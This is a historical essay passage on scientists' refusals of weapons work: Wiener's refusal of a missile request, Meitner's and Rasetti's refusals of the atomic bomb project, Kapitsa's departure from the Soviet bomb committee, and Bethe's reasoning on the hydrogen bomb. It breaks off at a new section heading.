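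With small changes, the mathematics for aiming guns could also separate a message from the noise mixed with it, which radar engineers badly needed. Wiener and Bigelow also had to predict how pilots would behave, because a pilot who dodges is limited by his nervous system as well as his plane. They tested their predictor on volunteers chasing a spot of light with a deliberately awkward crank, and it could predict the pattern of movement about half a second ahead. Pilots and gunners seemed to steer by noticing their errors and correcting them, as some machines do. Wiener developed this comparison into cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and later warned about the field's dangers.

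The predictor was never used in combat. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a biography of Wiener in The New York Review of Books, explains that the army could not wait for it and chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories. Neither was accurate enough to shoot down aircraft reliably until 1944, when a new radar fuse let shells explode near an aircraft without hitting it.

The chemist Harold Urey also asked Wiener to help the atomic bomb project with separating uranium isotopes. Wiener thought he was not specially qualified for the problem, was busy with his predictors, and showed so little enthusiasm that he heard no more about it. He was later very glad to have had no share in the bomb. But he had hardly refused to join, since he never actually said no and, by his own account, the morality of warfare had not yet concerned him directly.

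The atomic bombings changed that. In the autumn of 1945, Wiener wrote a letter of resignation to the president of MIT, saying he would leave science because scientists had become the armourers of the military and lost control of their research. Kline, in *Wiener, Norbert*, says Wiener may never have sent it. Wiener stayed at MIT but stopped doing military work.

### The request

The *Atlantic*'s editor described the man who asked for the paper only as a research scientist at a great aircraft corporation. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, identifies him as an engineer at Boeing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* instead mentions an Air Force request in 1946. The editor's note, published at the time, supports Triclot's account that the request came from an aircraft company. Both accounts may describe the same request,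 since a company developing missiles was presumably working for the military.

The engineer wanted the paper for a project on controlled missiles and wrote to Wiener because it was out of print. Wiener had written it for the National Defense Research Committee, which ran much of the country's wartime weapons research. He did not give its title, but it may have been his February 1942 report to the committee, which sets out his theory of prediction. If so, Wiener made it publicly available two years after refusing to send it, since the report came out as an ordinary book in 1949 (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2015).

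Like Rotblat, Wiener later misremembered some details. In his autobiography, he places the request among the events of autumn 1944 and before his reaction to Hiroshima, although his letter had cited Hiroshima as a reason for refusing. He also remembers the man asking about his newer work. The letter is better evidence on both points. Wiener adds that a colleague suggested publishing the letter, and that he might have hesitated if he had thought about how deeply it would commit him.

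### The argument of the letter

Wiener began by telling the engineer that he was free to ask for a copy of the paper from the government organisation it belonged to. But the engineer had asked Wiener personally, and by custom scholars gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it. Wiener argued that scholars now had to reconsider this custom, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act".

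Wiener did not want wartime secrecy to continue in peacetime. Security rules had kept even scientists on the same project from talking to each other, and he thought that keeping those rules would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually kill science. He preferred to decide for himself what to hold back. He admitted that acting as his own censor might sound arbitrary, but said he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

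Wiener argued that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He added that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use it. This was too strong, since he says in his own autobiography that international morality and policy had held Germany back from using poison gas against cities.

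He then argued that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that they gave American civilians no protection. His objection to this request depends on that claim, which is the weakest in the letter. Guided missiles can also be used to shoot down bombers, a problem Wiener had spent much of the war trying to solve. He also dismissed deterrence, the argument that had persuaded Rotblat to work on the bomb, without discussing it. He wrote that possessing such missiles could only endanger the country by encouraging military arrogance.

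Wiener did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he concluded that he had to take responsibility for whom he gave his ideas to. He refused to supply the paper and did not expect to publish future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Yet Wiener conceded that the engineer could get the paper anyway with enough effort, so he could protest only "pro forma". He was glad the paper was hard to find, because that gave him an opportunity to raise the moral question. His refusal kept him out of missile work and let him put an argument to other scientists. We should judge it by those aims, since he never claimed it would delay a missile.

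### The Harvard symposium

Wiener had also promised to speak at a symposium on computing at Harvard on 7–10 January 1947, sponsored jointly by Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), a report published the following month, records that 336 people from universities, industry and government attended. They saw a calculator that Harvard was assembling for the Navy, a rear admiral gave one of the opening addresses, and one paper was about firing tables for guns.

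Two other invitations help explain why he withdrew. At a Princeton meeting on applied mathematics, he had described his prediction theory, knowing that it could eventually have military uses but counting on the talk's abstractness and his colleagues' inertia to prevent immediate ones. Then a former MIT colleague, without consulting him, put his name forward for a computing project in California. The project came under the civilian Bureau of Standards, but Wiener expected the armed services to monopolise its facilities for years, and the job would have meant secrecy and a police examination of his opinions. He thought of his letter and said no, though he admitted that he would probably have refused anyway because he did not see himself as an administrator.

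Wiener had turned down one military association and felt he could not keep another. About two weeks before the symposium, he asked its organiser, Howard Aiken, to release him, and understood that there was time to take his name off the list of speakers. Aiken instead crossed it out on the printed programmes, which went to participants and the press. When reporters asked Wiener whether this was connected to his letter, he said it was. Aiken decided that Wiener had plotted to discredit him. This is Wiener's account, given nine years later. The published programme does omit him, but that doesn't establish who was to blame for the row.

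Strand reports in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that the withdrawal made national news, although she places the symposium at MIT. The withdrawal also went further than the letter. Wiener was declining to take part in a military event, not keeping a particular result from a particular user, since the organisers planned to publish all the papers. The final session opened with a talk on publication and classification by Samuel Caldwell, the MIT professor who had classified Wiener's own ideas about prediction as soon as he heard them.

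### What he wrote in *Cybernetics*

Wiener spent part of 1947 writing *Cybernetics*, published the next year. In a passage since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he explained that well before Nagasaki he had seen another development with enormous possibilities for good and evil. A fast computer connected to artificial sense organs and motors could run a factory without workers. He expected this to devalue the human brain, at least for simpler decisions, as the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. A person of average ability might then have nothing to sell that was worth buying.

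Wiener says in his autobiography that he toyed for some time with suppressing his ideas, as a kind of personal secrecy to match the government's. He decided this was impossible because other people would have the same ideas and might pay less attention to the social dangers. He put it more harshly in *Cybernetics*, writing that the new techniques "belong to the age" and that suppression could only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

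Wiener instead recommended that scientists make sure a large public understood where the work was leading, and that they confine their own efforts to fields such as physiology and psychology, which were "most remote from war and exploitation". Some colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh what they were contributing to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this a very slight hope.

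Wiener followed his own advice and went first to the trade unions, where a few senior people listened sympathetically but could do little to help. He thought union officials were too absorbed in disputes over wages and conditions to consider the future of labour as a whole. He did better with Walter Reuther, leader of the United Automobile Workers. In 1949 he warned Reuther that automation would cause large-scale unemployment, and Reuther publicised his ideas in union journals. Triclot reports that the two considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, though nothing came of it. Wiener also spoke to managers and engineers. He found their audience much larger and more socially aware in December 1952 than in 1949, and was proud that some of the change might be due to him.

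In his research he moved towards physiology, continuing experiments in Mexico with his friend Arturo Rosenblueth and working on artificial limbs and brain waves.

### Whether the two texts are consistent

According to Triclot, Wiener at first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself, but after some time he realised that others would soon reach the same results. The change was less clear-cut than this account suggests, because Wiener kept refusing to share some results while he was recommending publicity. In November 1948, after he had finished *Cybernetics*, he published a follow-up to his letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Strand quotes him as writing that he still saw no reason to hand over any result that he thought people would not use in the best interests of science and humanity.

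Wiener's position is coherent if we distinguish refusing a request from suppressing a field. He could decline to help one missile project by himself, but to suppress automatic control he would have had to stop everyone else who might develop it. In both texts he accepts that other people can supply what he withholds, which is the main premise of the replaceability argument. This counts against suppression, which is meant to prevent a technique's use, but much less against his refusal, which he had already called pro forma. He refused because he did not want to take part in the bombing himself, and that reason remains even if the engineer gets the paper from someone else.

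Wiener also wrote in the letter that he did not expect to publish anything that might do damage in the hands of militarists. Yet he then published *Cybernetics* and, in 1949, his book on prediction, knowing that people could use this kind of theory in weapons. Either he dropped the pledge or he had meant only work with a fairly direct military use. His conduct at Princeton suggests the second, but that limit was vague, and he had just warned publicly that sharing information can do harm.

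If suppressing the work leaves a field to the worst people in it, as Wiener's remark about venal engineers suggests, then moving to physiology does the same to some extent. He did not resolve this difficulty, but he hoped that an informed public would restrain the people who stayed. That could work only if the public had some power over them, and the unions he had begun with could barely find time to discuss the subject.

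### Critics in 1947

Scientists disagreed about the letter. Strand says many in the movement for international control of atomic energy admired it, but it disturbed people who believed knowledge belonged to the world at large. At General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, scientists were already debating whether those who built the bomb were as guilty as the generals who decided to use it. Kurt Vonnegut worked for the company, where his brother Bernard was a scientist. He wrote a short story about a professor who refuses to become a weapon for the military, an idea Strand traces to Wiener.

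The most detailed criticism came from the left, in James Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), a two-part article for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*. Fenwick began by calling the letter the credo of an honest and courageous man, and he agreed that the military had taken over almost all serious research. In the second part, a week later, he argued that Wiener's position was of limited use. He added that critics whom he did not name, with lower moral standards but more consistent logic, had already attacked it successfully.

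Fenwick objected that nobody can tell in advance which results will be militarily useful, and asked why Wiener would suppress some information for its possible military use but not all new data. He also asked how anyone could condemn missiles for killing civilians while accepting the same slaughter from bombers, and why it was moral to kill a conscripted civilian but not his neighbour. He thought it unfair to blame the military for misusing science, because scientists had brought nuclear fission to the army and navy's attention and had pushed for the bomb against the short-sightedness of senior officers.

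Fenwick's more general argument was that research had become too expensive for individuals, and only big business or the government could pay for it. He put the wartime research contracts of Harvard, MIT and Columbia at more than $200 million. He concluded that a scientist who refused on his own could make only a "brave but utopian gesture", and that only socialism would remove the causes of war.

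Wiener answers some of this in his later writing, though he does not mention Fenwick. The first objection is a good one, and Wiener more or less accepted it in *Cybernetics*, where he proposed choosing a field far from war instead of judging each result. He also never defended the bombing of cities by ordinary means. In the autobiography he says that, for the people killed, it makes very little difference whether the bomb is atomic. But he argued that a few thousand people could now threaten to destroy millions at little immediate risk to themselves, whereas earlier wars had needed the prolonged cooperation of whole populations. This is a better argument against guided missiles than the one in the letter, because it doesn't depend on their being useful only against civilians.

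Wiener had no real answer on money. He agreed with much of Fenwick's diagnosis and kept attacking what he called the science factory, but he thought scientists could refuse to work in such a factory without waiting for the economic system to change.

### Fame, funding and von Neumann

Dyson says the letter immediately made Wiener as famous as he had been as a child prodigy, and he remained well known as a political activist for the rest of his life. His books *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) became best sellers. By 1960 he was warning that machines might carry out purposes their makers had not really intended.

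His professional losses are harder to measure. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), which relies on Kline's research, argues that his stance cut his career short in many ways. During the 1950s, American cybernetics was centred on two military-funded laboratories, one at MIT and one at the University of Illinois, and Wiener was largely uninvolved. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner to head its new cybernetics unit.

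There is good evidence that Wiener refused military money. He may also have refused all other government money, but that claim rests on Dyson's general statement that he decided to have nothing more to do with government or industry and would not accept US government money for his research. Technology and Society says only that he avoided grants from the Department of Defense. Kline says that he gave up military work, and Triclot that he left computing because most of its funding was military or military-related. None of these accounts mentions him turning down a civilian federal grant. He did not avoid industry altogether, since he gave talks to managers, and Dyson himself describes him advising the Indian government on industrial policy. He also kept his salary at MIT, which continued to do a great deal of military research.

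John von Neumann, an equally famous mathematician, made the opposite choice. The two had been close. In January 1945 they held a private meeting in Princeton about computers, communication and the brain, and that spring Wiener tried to recruit von Neumann to run MIT's mathematics department. Von Neumann was also working for Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. *The Preliminary Phase of the Princeton Meeting* argues that the laboratory's need for calculations shaped what he wanted from the collaboration. Early in 1945 he asked two colleagues to use ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, for calculations on a hydrogen bomb. His relations with Wiener cooled that autumn, after Hiroshima.

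In a 1980 joint biography, Steve Heims presents Wiener and von Neumann as the good genius of peace and the evil genius of war. Dyson objects that they continued to respect each other, and cites a long, friendly letter about the brain that von Neumann sent in November 1946. Wiener also recommended Bigelow, his partner on the gun predictor, for the computer that von Neumann began building at Princeton that year, and Bigelow became its chief engineer. Wiener evidently did not expect his friends to follow his rule.

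Von Neumann gained far more influence than Wiener over how Americans built computers. Wiener might not have gained as much even if he had accepted the work on offer, because he was badly suited to it. He believed that the secrecy and administration of the California job would have broken him down within a few months. During the war he had taken Benzedrine to keep up with imaginary deadlines and found that it made him too talkative for someone with secrets to keep.

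### The break with McCulloch

Wiener's other great loss, his break with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and his group, was unrelated to weapons. McCulloch had moved to MIT with several brilliant younger colleagues to study the brain with Wiener. Around the end of 1951 Wiener abruptly cut off all contact with them, and McCulloch never learned why. According to the biography Dyson reviewed, Wiener's wife Margaret had told him, falsely, that members of the group had seduced their daughter, and he did not try to check. Dyson finds the evidence against her convincing on the whole but notes that it comes from a single informant, Rosenblueth, who told the story ten years later.

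The break did particular damage because Wiener had chosen in 1947 to turn from military computing to physiology, and now he lost his best collaborators there too. Dyson exaggerates in saying that it ended Wiener's work in biology, since in 1956 Wiener was describing a joint study of brain waves with Massachusetts General Hospital. But the break probably did more than the letter to end his hope of joining cybernetics and biology into one science.

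Neither event is enough to explain why cybernetics declined. Kline dates its loss of prestige in Western Europe and North America to the 1960s, when scientists questioned its rigour and its claim to apply to everything. Triclot thinks the field broke up because its research programmes diverged. In the Soviet Union, where philosophers had at first condemned Wiener, cybernetics flourished from the 1950s. In the United States, the military kept funding cybernetics for years after Wiener refused its money, so his refusal can't have cut off the field's funding.

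## Physicists who declined to build the bomb: Meitner, Rasetti and Kapitsa

Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti, who had both done some of the physics that made the atomic bomb possible, refused to work on it while it was still a secret and nobody could be sure it would work. By the time Wiener refused to send out his paper, everyone knew what the bomb could do to a city. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked Stalin in late 1945 to release him from the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb, and lost his laboratory the following year. Admirers say all three refused on principle, but there is little evidence that this was Kapitsa's reason.

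### Meitner's answer

Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out in the winter of 1938–39 that uranium atoms were splitting. She had fled Germany a few months before and was living in Sweden. Accounts usually date her invitation to work on the bomb to 1943, when Britain was choosing scientists to send to Los Alamos. Frisch went, but in popular accounts Meitner replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!"

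The quotation is better known than its origin. The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* prints it at the top of Meitner's biography, although she refused to join the project. The mathematician Y Cooper, in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, quotes the same words as fact, without saying who asked Meitner, when, or who heard her answer. To check the wording, we would need a letter or the recollection of someone she said it to. Meitner's first language was German, so the English may also be a translation or paraphrase.

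There is much less reason to doubt that Meitner refused. Marnham also lists her among the leading physicists who would have nothing to do with the project, and nobody claims that she worked on it.

If the quotation is roughly accurate, Meitner's objection was unconditional. Unlike Rotblat, she made no exception for a German bomb or any other emergency. She can hardly have underestimated the Nazis, since she came from a Jewish family and had narrowly escaped them. But the quotation is a single sentence, and she may have had other reasons for refusing. She was about 65, and accepting would have meant crossing the Atlantic in wartime to live on an army site.

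### Rasetti and the Montreal Laboratory

Franco Rasetti had learned some of his techniques from Meitner. He spent 1931–32 at her institute outside Berlin learning to work with radioactive materials, according to Battimelli's obituary, *Franco Rasetti* (2002). He then prepared the radioactive sources for his friend Enrico Fermi's group in Rome. In October 1934 the group discovered that neutrons slowed by water or paraffin cause nuclear reactions much more readily. Slow neutrons later made reactors possible, and reactors produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. None of the young physicists foresaw these uses, although the director of their institute made them take out a patent.

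Italy's racial laws of 1938 drove most of Rasetti's friends abroad. He followed in 1939, to start a physics department at Université Laval in Quebec City. Britain wanted its bomb programme out of range of German aircraft, and according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project*, Canada agreed in 1942 to house it. The new Montreal Laboratory needed people who understood neutrons, and Rasetti, who was working nearby in Quebec City, was one of the best in the world.

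Accounts differ on when the laboratory approached him. Battimelli says it was early 1943. Saverio Braccini, a physicist who has studied Rasetti's life, dates the invitation to September 1942 in the University of Bern's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*. In his account, Rasetti ended the discussion a few days later in an office at the University of Montreal, saying it was useless to insist because his answer was final. The recruiters may have tried twice. Either way, Rasetti refused about a year or more before Rotblat reached Los Alamos, while a German bomb still seemed a serious possibility.

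Braccini says that the laboratory offered Rasetti ideal working conditions, a very attractive salary and a prominent position. As an Italian national, he was officially an enemy alien in Canada, which made it awkward to turn down war work. He also expected that refusing would leave him with only a marginal place in nuclear physics.

#### Two reasons for refusing

Battimelli gives two reasons for Rasetti's refusal: he had ethical objections to using science for destruction, and he disliked large, controlled enterprises. Retellings tend to leave out the second reason, but it deserves some weight. Rasetti liked to work alone on one problem until he had mastered it. At Laval he built more than sixty Geiger–Müller counters by himself and used them to make the first rough measurement of the lifetime of the muon, a short-lived particle found in cosmic rays. He would probably have been unhappy in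 Montreal even if the laboratory's work had had no military purpose. Documents collected in *Franco Rasetti*, the Italian edition of Ouellet (2023), show that he also turned down the directorship of a research centre run by Euratom, the European organisation for civil nuclear energy, and he can't have refused that post to avoid building weapons.

Even so, conscience seems to have mattered far more to Rasetti than to Rabi, because he expressed the same revulsion throughout the rest of his life. According to Université Laval (2000), he declared in the physics department in August 1945 that physics had sold its soul to the devil. His colleagues, who knew him as calm and meticulous, had rarely seen him like that. Soon after the war he wrote that he thanked God he had had nothing to do with the latest applications of physics, which had disgusted him so much that he was thinking of working only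 on geology and biology.

#### Out of physics

Braccini says Rasetti stopped all his research on neutrons as soon as he had refused, but Battimelli says Rasetti turned from neutrons to cosmic rays in 1941, before anyone had invited him to Montreal. Rasetti also loved natural history before he loved physics. He collected insects with his father as a small boy, published an article on them at seventeen, and took up physics only because Fermi persuaded him.

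At Laval, Rasetti began collecting trilobites, extinct sea creatures some 500 million years old, and the hobby gradually displaced his work in physics. He moved to Johns Hopkins University in 1947 as a professor of physics but did very little more research in the subject. In 1952 he won the Charles Doolittle Walcott medal for his work on trilobites, and he later became an authority on alpine flowers. Battimelli attributes much of this change to the growth of large laboratories after the war, which left less and less room for the kind of physics Rasetti enjoyed. The bomb probably hastened a change he might have made anyway.

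Rasetti's conscience troubled him even though he had refused. In 1973, aged 72, he broke down and was in a psychiatric hospital in Florence, crying out about the bomb. Ouellet, who visited him in Belgium in 1990 and 1997, found he disliked discussing what had come of the Rome experiments. He told her bitterly that it would have been better never to have begun them, but that nobody can stop research. Wiener had reached much the same conclusion about suppressing automatic control.

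Someone who refuses to join a weapons project may still have contributed to it. Rasetti did no work for the bomb project, but he had already published some of the knowledge it used, at a time when he had no reason to think of weapons. The same is true of Meitner, and both could withhold only their future work.

### Born and Rabi

Marnham names Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics, alongside Meitner. It isn't clear from this whether anyone offered Born a post or he just made it known that he wouldn't take one.

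Isidor Rabi, who chose radar over Los Alamos but still advised the laboratory, is a poor example of conscientious refusal. His radar work helped to bomb German cities, which by his own account did not trouble him much, "because they were Nazis". His strongest moral objection came in 1949, when he and Fermi sat on the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission about the hydrogen bomb. As Lamperti recounts, they called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, but the government went ahead.

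### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

Pyotr Kapitsa worked with Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge for thirteen years. When he visited home in 1934, the Soviet authorities told him that he could not go back. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it, and he found that writing to the country's leaders was the best way to get anything done. When the police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day. The authorities released Landau a year later, after Kapitsa vouched for his behaviour. During the war Kapitsa ran the government's oxygen agency, and in 1945 he received the country's highest civilian honour for that work.

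After Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, the long-serving secret police chief, in charge. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) reports that only two of the committee's nine members were scientists. One was Igor Kurchatov, who directed the research, and the other was Kapitsa, who in 1942 had doubted that Kurchatov could manage the project.

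Kapitsa first asked to leave the bomb project in a letter to Stalin on 3 October 1945. The letter was partly about the oxygen agency, where Beria had just proposed making a hostile rival Kapitsa's deputy. Kapitsa reminded Stalin that a patriarch had once stood beside the emperor, and said the country would sooner or later have to raise scientists to that rank. In the meantime, he wrote, men like Beria should learn to respect scientists. He asked Stalin to release him from his administrative duties, including those on the bomb project and at the oxygen agency, but Stalin did not reply.

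On 25 November Kapitsa wrote to Stalin again, this time only about the bomb. He thought the committee was unimaginatively following the American route when it should be looking for a quicker and cheaper one. He wanted to concentrate on a single method under a single commander, and to require a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. He wrote that Beria held the conductor's baton but did not understand the score. Kapitsa felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way", so he asked again to leave. In a postscript he told Stalin that he would like Beria to see the letter.

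Stalin showed it to Beria and released Kapitsa from the committee in December. The historian David Holloway describes what followed in The New York Review of Books. In April 1946 Stalin sent Kapitsa a short, friendly note, the only letter he ever wrote to him, saying they might meet. Beria was alarmed and asked permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin refused, but promised to remove him. A special commission then condemned the oxygen process for which the state had honoured Kapitsa a year earlier, and in August Stalin dismissed him from his institute.

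Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) says that he went under house arrest on the same day, 17 August. That term may overstate his confinement. Kapitsa had to do his research in a small laboratory at his country house, but he also taught at Moscow State University for two years. He lost that job in 1949 after missing a session celebrating Stalin's seventieth birthday. He did not get his institute back until January 1955, almost two years after Stalin died.

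#### Conscience or a quarrel

For decades many people in the West believed that Kapitsa had refused to build nuclear weapons. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated this account from The New York Times, which got it from American scientists back from the Soviet Union. According to Holloway, the story began with Beria, who read the November letter and then spread the claim that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. People in the West took what was a dangerous accusation in Moscow as evidence of a moral stand.

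The letters became public in 1989, and they support a different explanation. Holloway concludes that Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, not to a Soviet bomb. Kozhevnikov goes further and suggests that the offers to resign were rhetorical, a way of saying that Kapitsa could run the project better himself. Kapitsa complained that he disagreed with most of his comrades as well as with Beria. Those comrades probably included Kurchatov, who was pursuing several methods at once. Kapitsa had also asked to leave the oxygen agency, but he stayed on as its head after Stalin removed him from the bomb committee. His son told PBS that Kapitsa lost his committee seat and then his institute because of trouble with Beria.

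On the available evidence, Kapitsa left the bomb project because he could not control it, not for reasons of conscience. The best argument for a moral motive is that he would have left it out of his letters to Stalin. As Holloway says, he had to argue from premises that Soviet leaders shared, and they did not think the weapon was wrong. The lack of any moral objection in the letters therefore doesn't prove much. But Kapitsa also sent Stalin advice on building the bomb faster, which is harder to explain if he wanted no part in it. During his years out of favour, he worked on using directed energy beams against aircraft and missiles. That could fit an objection to atomic bombs in particular, but not an objection to military research. Kozhevnikov was writing when much of the project's archive was still secret, and later documents may change the picture.

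### Refusing at the start and leaving midway

Rotblat had no reason to leave until he got news about Germany. Meitner and Rasetti could refuse knowing little more than how fission worked, because someone who objects to a weapon whatever the enemy is doing doesn't need to know what the enemy is doing.

Rasetti therefore disagreed with Rotblat, rather than reaching in 1942 or 1943 the conclusion Rotblat reached in 1944. Rotblat thought the danger from Germany justified the work at that time, and Rasetti did not. We now know that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which makes refusing look safer than it did then. If Germany had been close, and enough physicists had followed Rasetti, the Allies might have had no bomb to deter it with. Anyone who defends Rasetti's choice has to accept that risk or argue that deterrence would have failed anyway, as Rotblat came to believe.

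Scientists who refuse at the start usually suffer less than those who leave later. Rasetti gave up a salary and a prominent position, but he kept his job at Laval and went on publishing. Rotblat, who knew secrets when he left, had to deal with security officers. Kapitsa suffered much more than either and nearly lost his life. That shows how dangerous it was to quarrel with Beria, but very little about whether Kapitsa acted from conscience.

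Hardly anyone noticed that Meitner and Rasetti had refused, because they had no posts to leave and the people who had invited them had to keep the project secret. Ouellet's biography of Rasetti, whose original French title refers to his refusal to work on the bomb, came out in 2000, more than half a century after the refusal itself. Kapitsa's criticism of Beria became known sooner. Rumours of his November letter circulated for many years before anyone published it, and his line about the conductor and the score became a common metaphor among physicists.

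### The refusals nobody recorded

Refusals to join are easy to miss because they leave so few records. Someone who declines may have had only a conversation, perhaps with a recruiter who could not say what the work was, whereas someone who leaves a laboratory has a personnel file and a departure date. Many people can also avoid the question without saying no, as Wiener did when Harold Urey approached him about the bomb. We know that Ludwik Wertenstein would not have worked on a bomb only because Rotblat remembered asking him.

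Meitner, Rasetti, Born and Rabi were all eminent before the war, so biographers had other reasons to write about them. A junior physicist who told his professor in 1943 that he would rather stay in teaching would not have attracted a biographer. Recruiters may also have avoided people whose views they knew, who would then have had no offer to refuse.

These refusals affect what we can infer from the claim that only Rotblat left Los Alamos on moral grounds. Suppose that recruiters approach 1,000 scientists, that 100 decline on principle, and that one of the 900 who accept later leaves for the same kind of reason. A count of departures would show that one scientist in 900 acted on conscience. Including the refusals raises the figure to 101 in 1,000, or about one in ten. The numbers are invented, but counting only the people inside a project does make conscience look rarer than it was, because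 those most likely to object had already declined to join. Counts of resignations from AI companies likewise leave out people who never applied.

The record can also make principled refusals seem more common than they were. Writers like such stories, and they have readily read one into Kapitsa's dispute about management and Rabi's preference for radar. No one has found evidence of many forgotten refusers, either. Many scientists who had doubts about the project seem to have joined it anyway. Robert Bacher, a physicist at Rabi's radar laboratory, said that many people there thought it crazy to take men off radar for "this fool's project", and then he moved to Los Alamos himself.

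## Hans Bethe and the argument that someone else will do it

Like Robert Bacher, Hans Bethe joined a weapons project that he had doubts about. He refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, argued against it in print the next year, and then helped to design it. He later justified this by saying that someone else would have done the work if he had not. Wiener had also expected missile work to go ahead without him, but he did not think that was a reason to help.

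### From refusal to the design team

Bethe, a refugee from Europe, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. At Los Alamos he led the Theoretical Division, which calculated how the bombs would explode. After the war he went back to teaching at Cornell University and helped found the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy.

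A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. It could be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicist Edward Teller, then a close friend of Bethe's, had wanted to build one since the early 1940s. Bethe had worked on the idea with him in the summer of 1942, according to *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), a history Bethe wrote in 1954 that stayed secret until about 1980.

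In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Teller tried to recruit Bethe for a hydrogen bomb effort. Bethe refused because, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory biography, he was firmly against building weapons of that size and was not convinced that anyone could build one. He also advised the government privately against a crash programme, as did Oppenheimer's advisory committee, which included Rabi and Fermi. President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950.

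Bethe then made his case to the public in *Scientific American*. *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) reprints the central passage, in which he called the moral question the most important one. He accepted that it might be better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but he thought that in a hydrogen bomb war Americans would lose many lives and "all our liberties and human values as well". Around the same time, in April 1950, he visited Los Alamos to defend the advisers who had opposed the bomb, and met almost universal hostility.

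The Korean War began that June, and Bethe agreed to join the project. He said his chief desire was "to clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work". This was a reasonable hope in 1950, because the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had checked the calculations Teller's group made in 1946 and found them wrong. Teller's design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Ulam and Enrico Fermi found more problems that summer. By January 1951, in Bethe's account, Teller obviously did not know how to save the programme.

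Two months later Teller and Ulam proposed a different design, in which X-rays from an atomic explosion would compress and ignite the fusion fuel. Bethe could no longer hope to prove the bomb impossible. He stayed and led the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb, as he had on the atomic bomb.

### Bethe's reasons

Garwin and von Hippel quote Bethe's later explanation: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would". He also thought he might still be "a force for disarmament" if he was around Los Alamos. He said this had seemed quite logical, but he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

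That explanation fits 1951 better than 1950. When Bethe first joined, he hoped to show that the bomb could not work, which Ulam and Fermi were already doing without him. He needed an excuse only once the new design convinced him that the bomb could work and he began helping to build it.

He had another reason. The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* reports that once Teller and Ulam had worked out how to make the bomb, Bethe believed the United States had to develop it before the Soviet Union did. This is hard to combine with the claim that somebody else would have done his work, because his joining could have helped get the bomb sooner only if he was less replaceable than he said. It also conflicts with his own article, in which he had considered the danger of Soviet domination and denied that it justified the weapon. Perhaps the war in Korea changed his mind about the danger. The remark about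 idealism suggests that he didn't think he had fully answered his own earlier argument.

By 1983 Bethe was saying that the hydrogen bomb had been unnecessary and "should not have been done". He may have been right, but American restraint would not necessarily have prevented the weapon from being built. Herbert York, who reprinted Bethe's history in a book about the decision to build the bomb, wrote in 1988 that the Soviet Union had begun its own programme in 1949 or earlier.

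Bethe did become a force for disarmament. He joined President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, and in 1957 he got the White House to set up a panel on a nuclear test ban, which he chaired. The panel produced the first design for a system to detect cheating. At an international conference in 1958, delegates settled on a network of 180 seismic stations, which they thought could detect underground explosions above five kilotons. Teller and his colleagues replied that the Soviet Union could muffle much larger tests in enormous caverns. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed only on the partial test ban treaty of 1963, which the Nuclear Museum says Bethe helped to negotiate.

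It is much less clear that he needed to build the hydrogen bomb to do any of this. He was advising the government before 1950, and physicists already respected him. Working on the weapon may have kept his knowledge current and protected him from the suspicion that fell on its opponents. But Rotblat campaigned for a test ban while working at a hospital medical school.

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe went to Los Alamos and called on scientists in every country to "cease and desist from work creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons". He said that individual scientists could influence the process "by withholding their skills" whether or not governments agreed to stop, although in 1951 he had thought that withholding his own would achieve nothing.

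Bethe's two positions can be partly reconciled. The Cold War had ended by the time of his appeal, so the fear of a Soviet lead was gone. He was also addressing all weapons scientists, and if they all stopped, there would be no "somebody else" to do the work. But an individual scientist could have answered the appeal with Bethe's own words from four decades earlier, and unfortunately Bethe doesn't seem to have explained what was wrong with them.

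### Harry Ellsberg leaves over the same weapon

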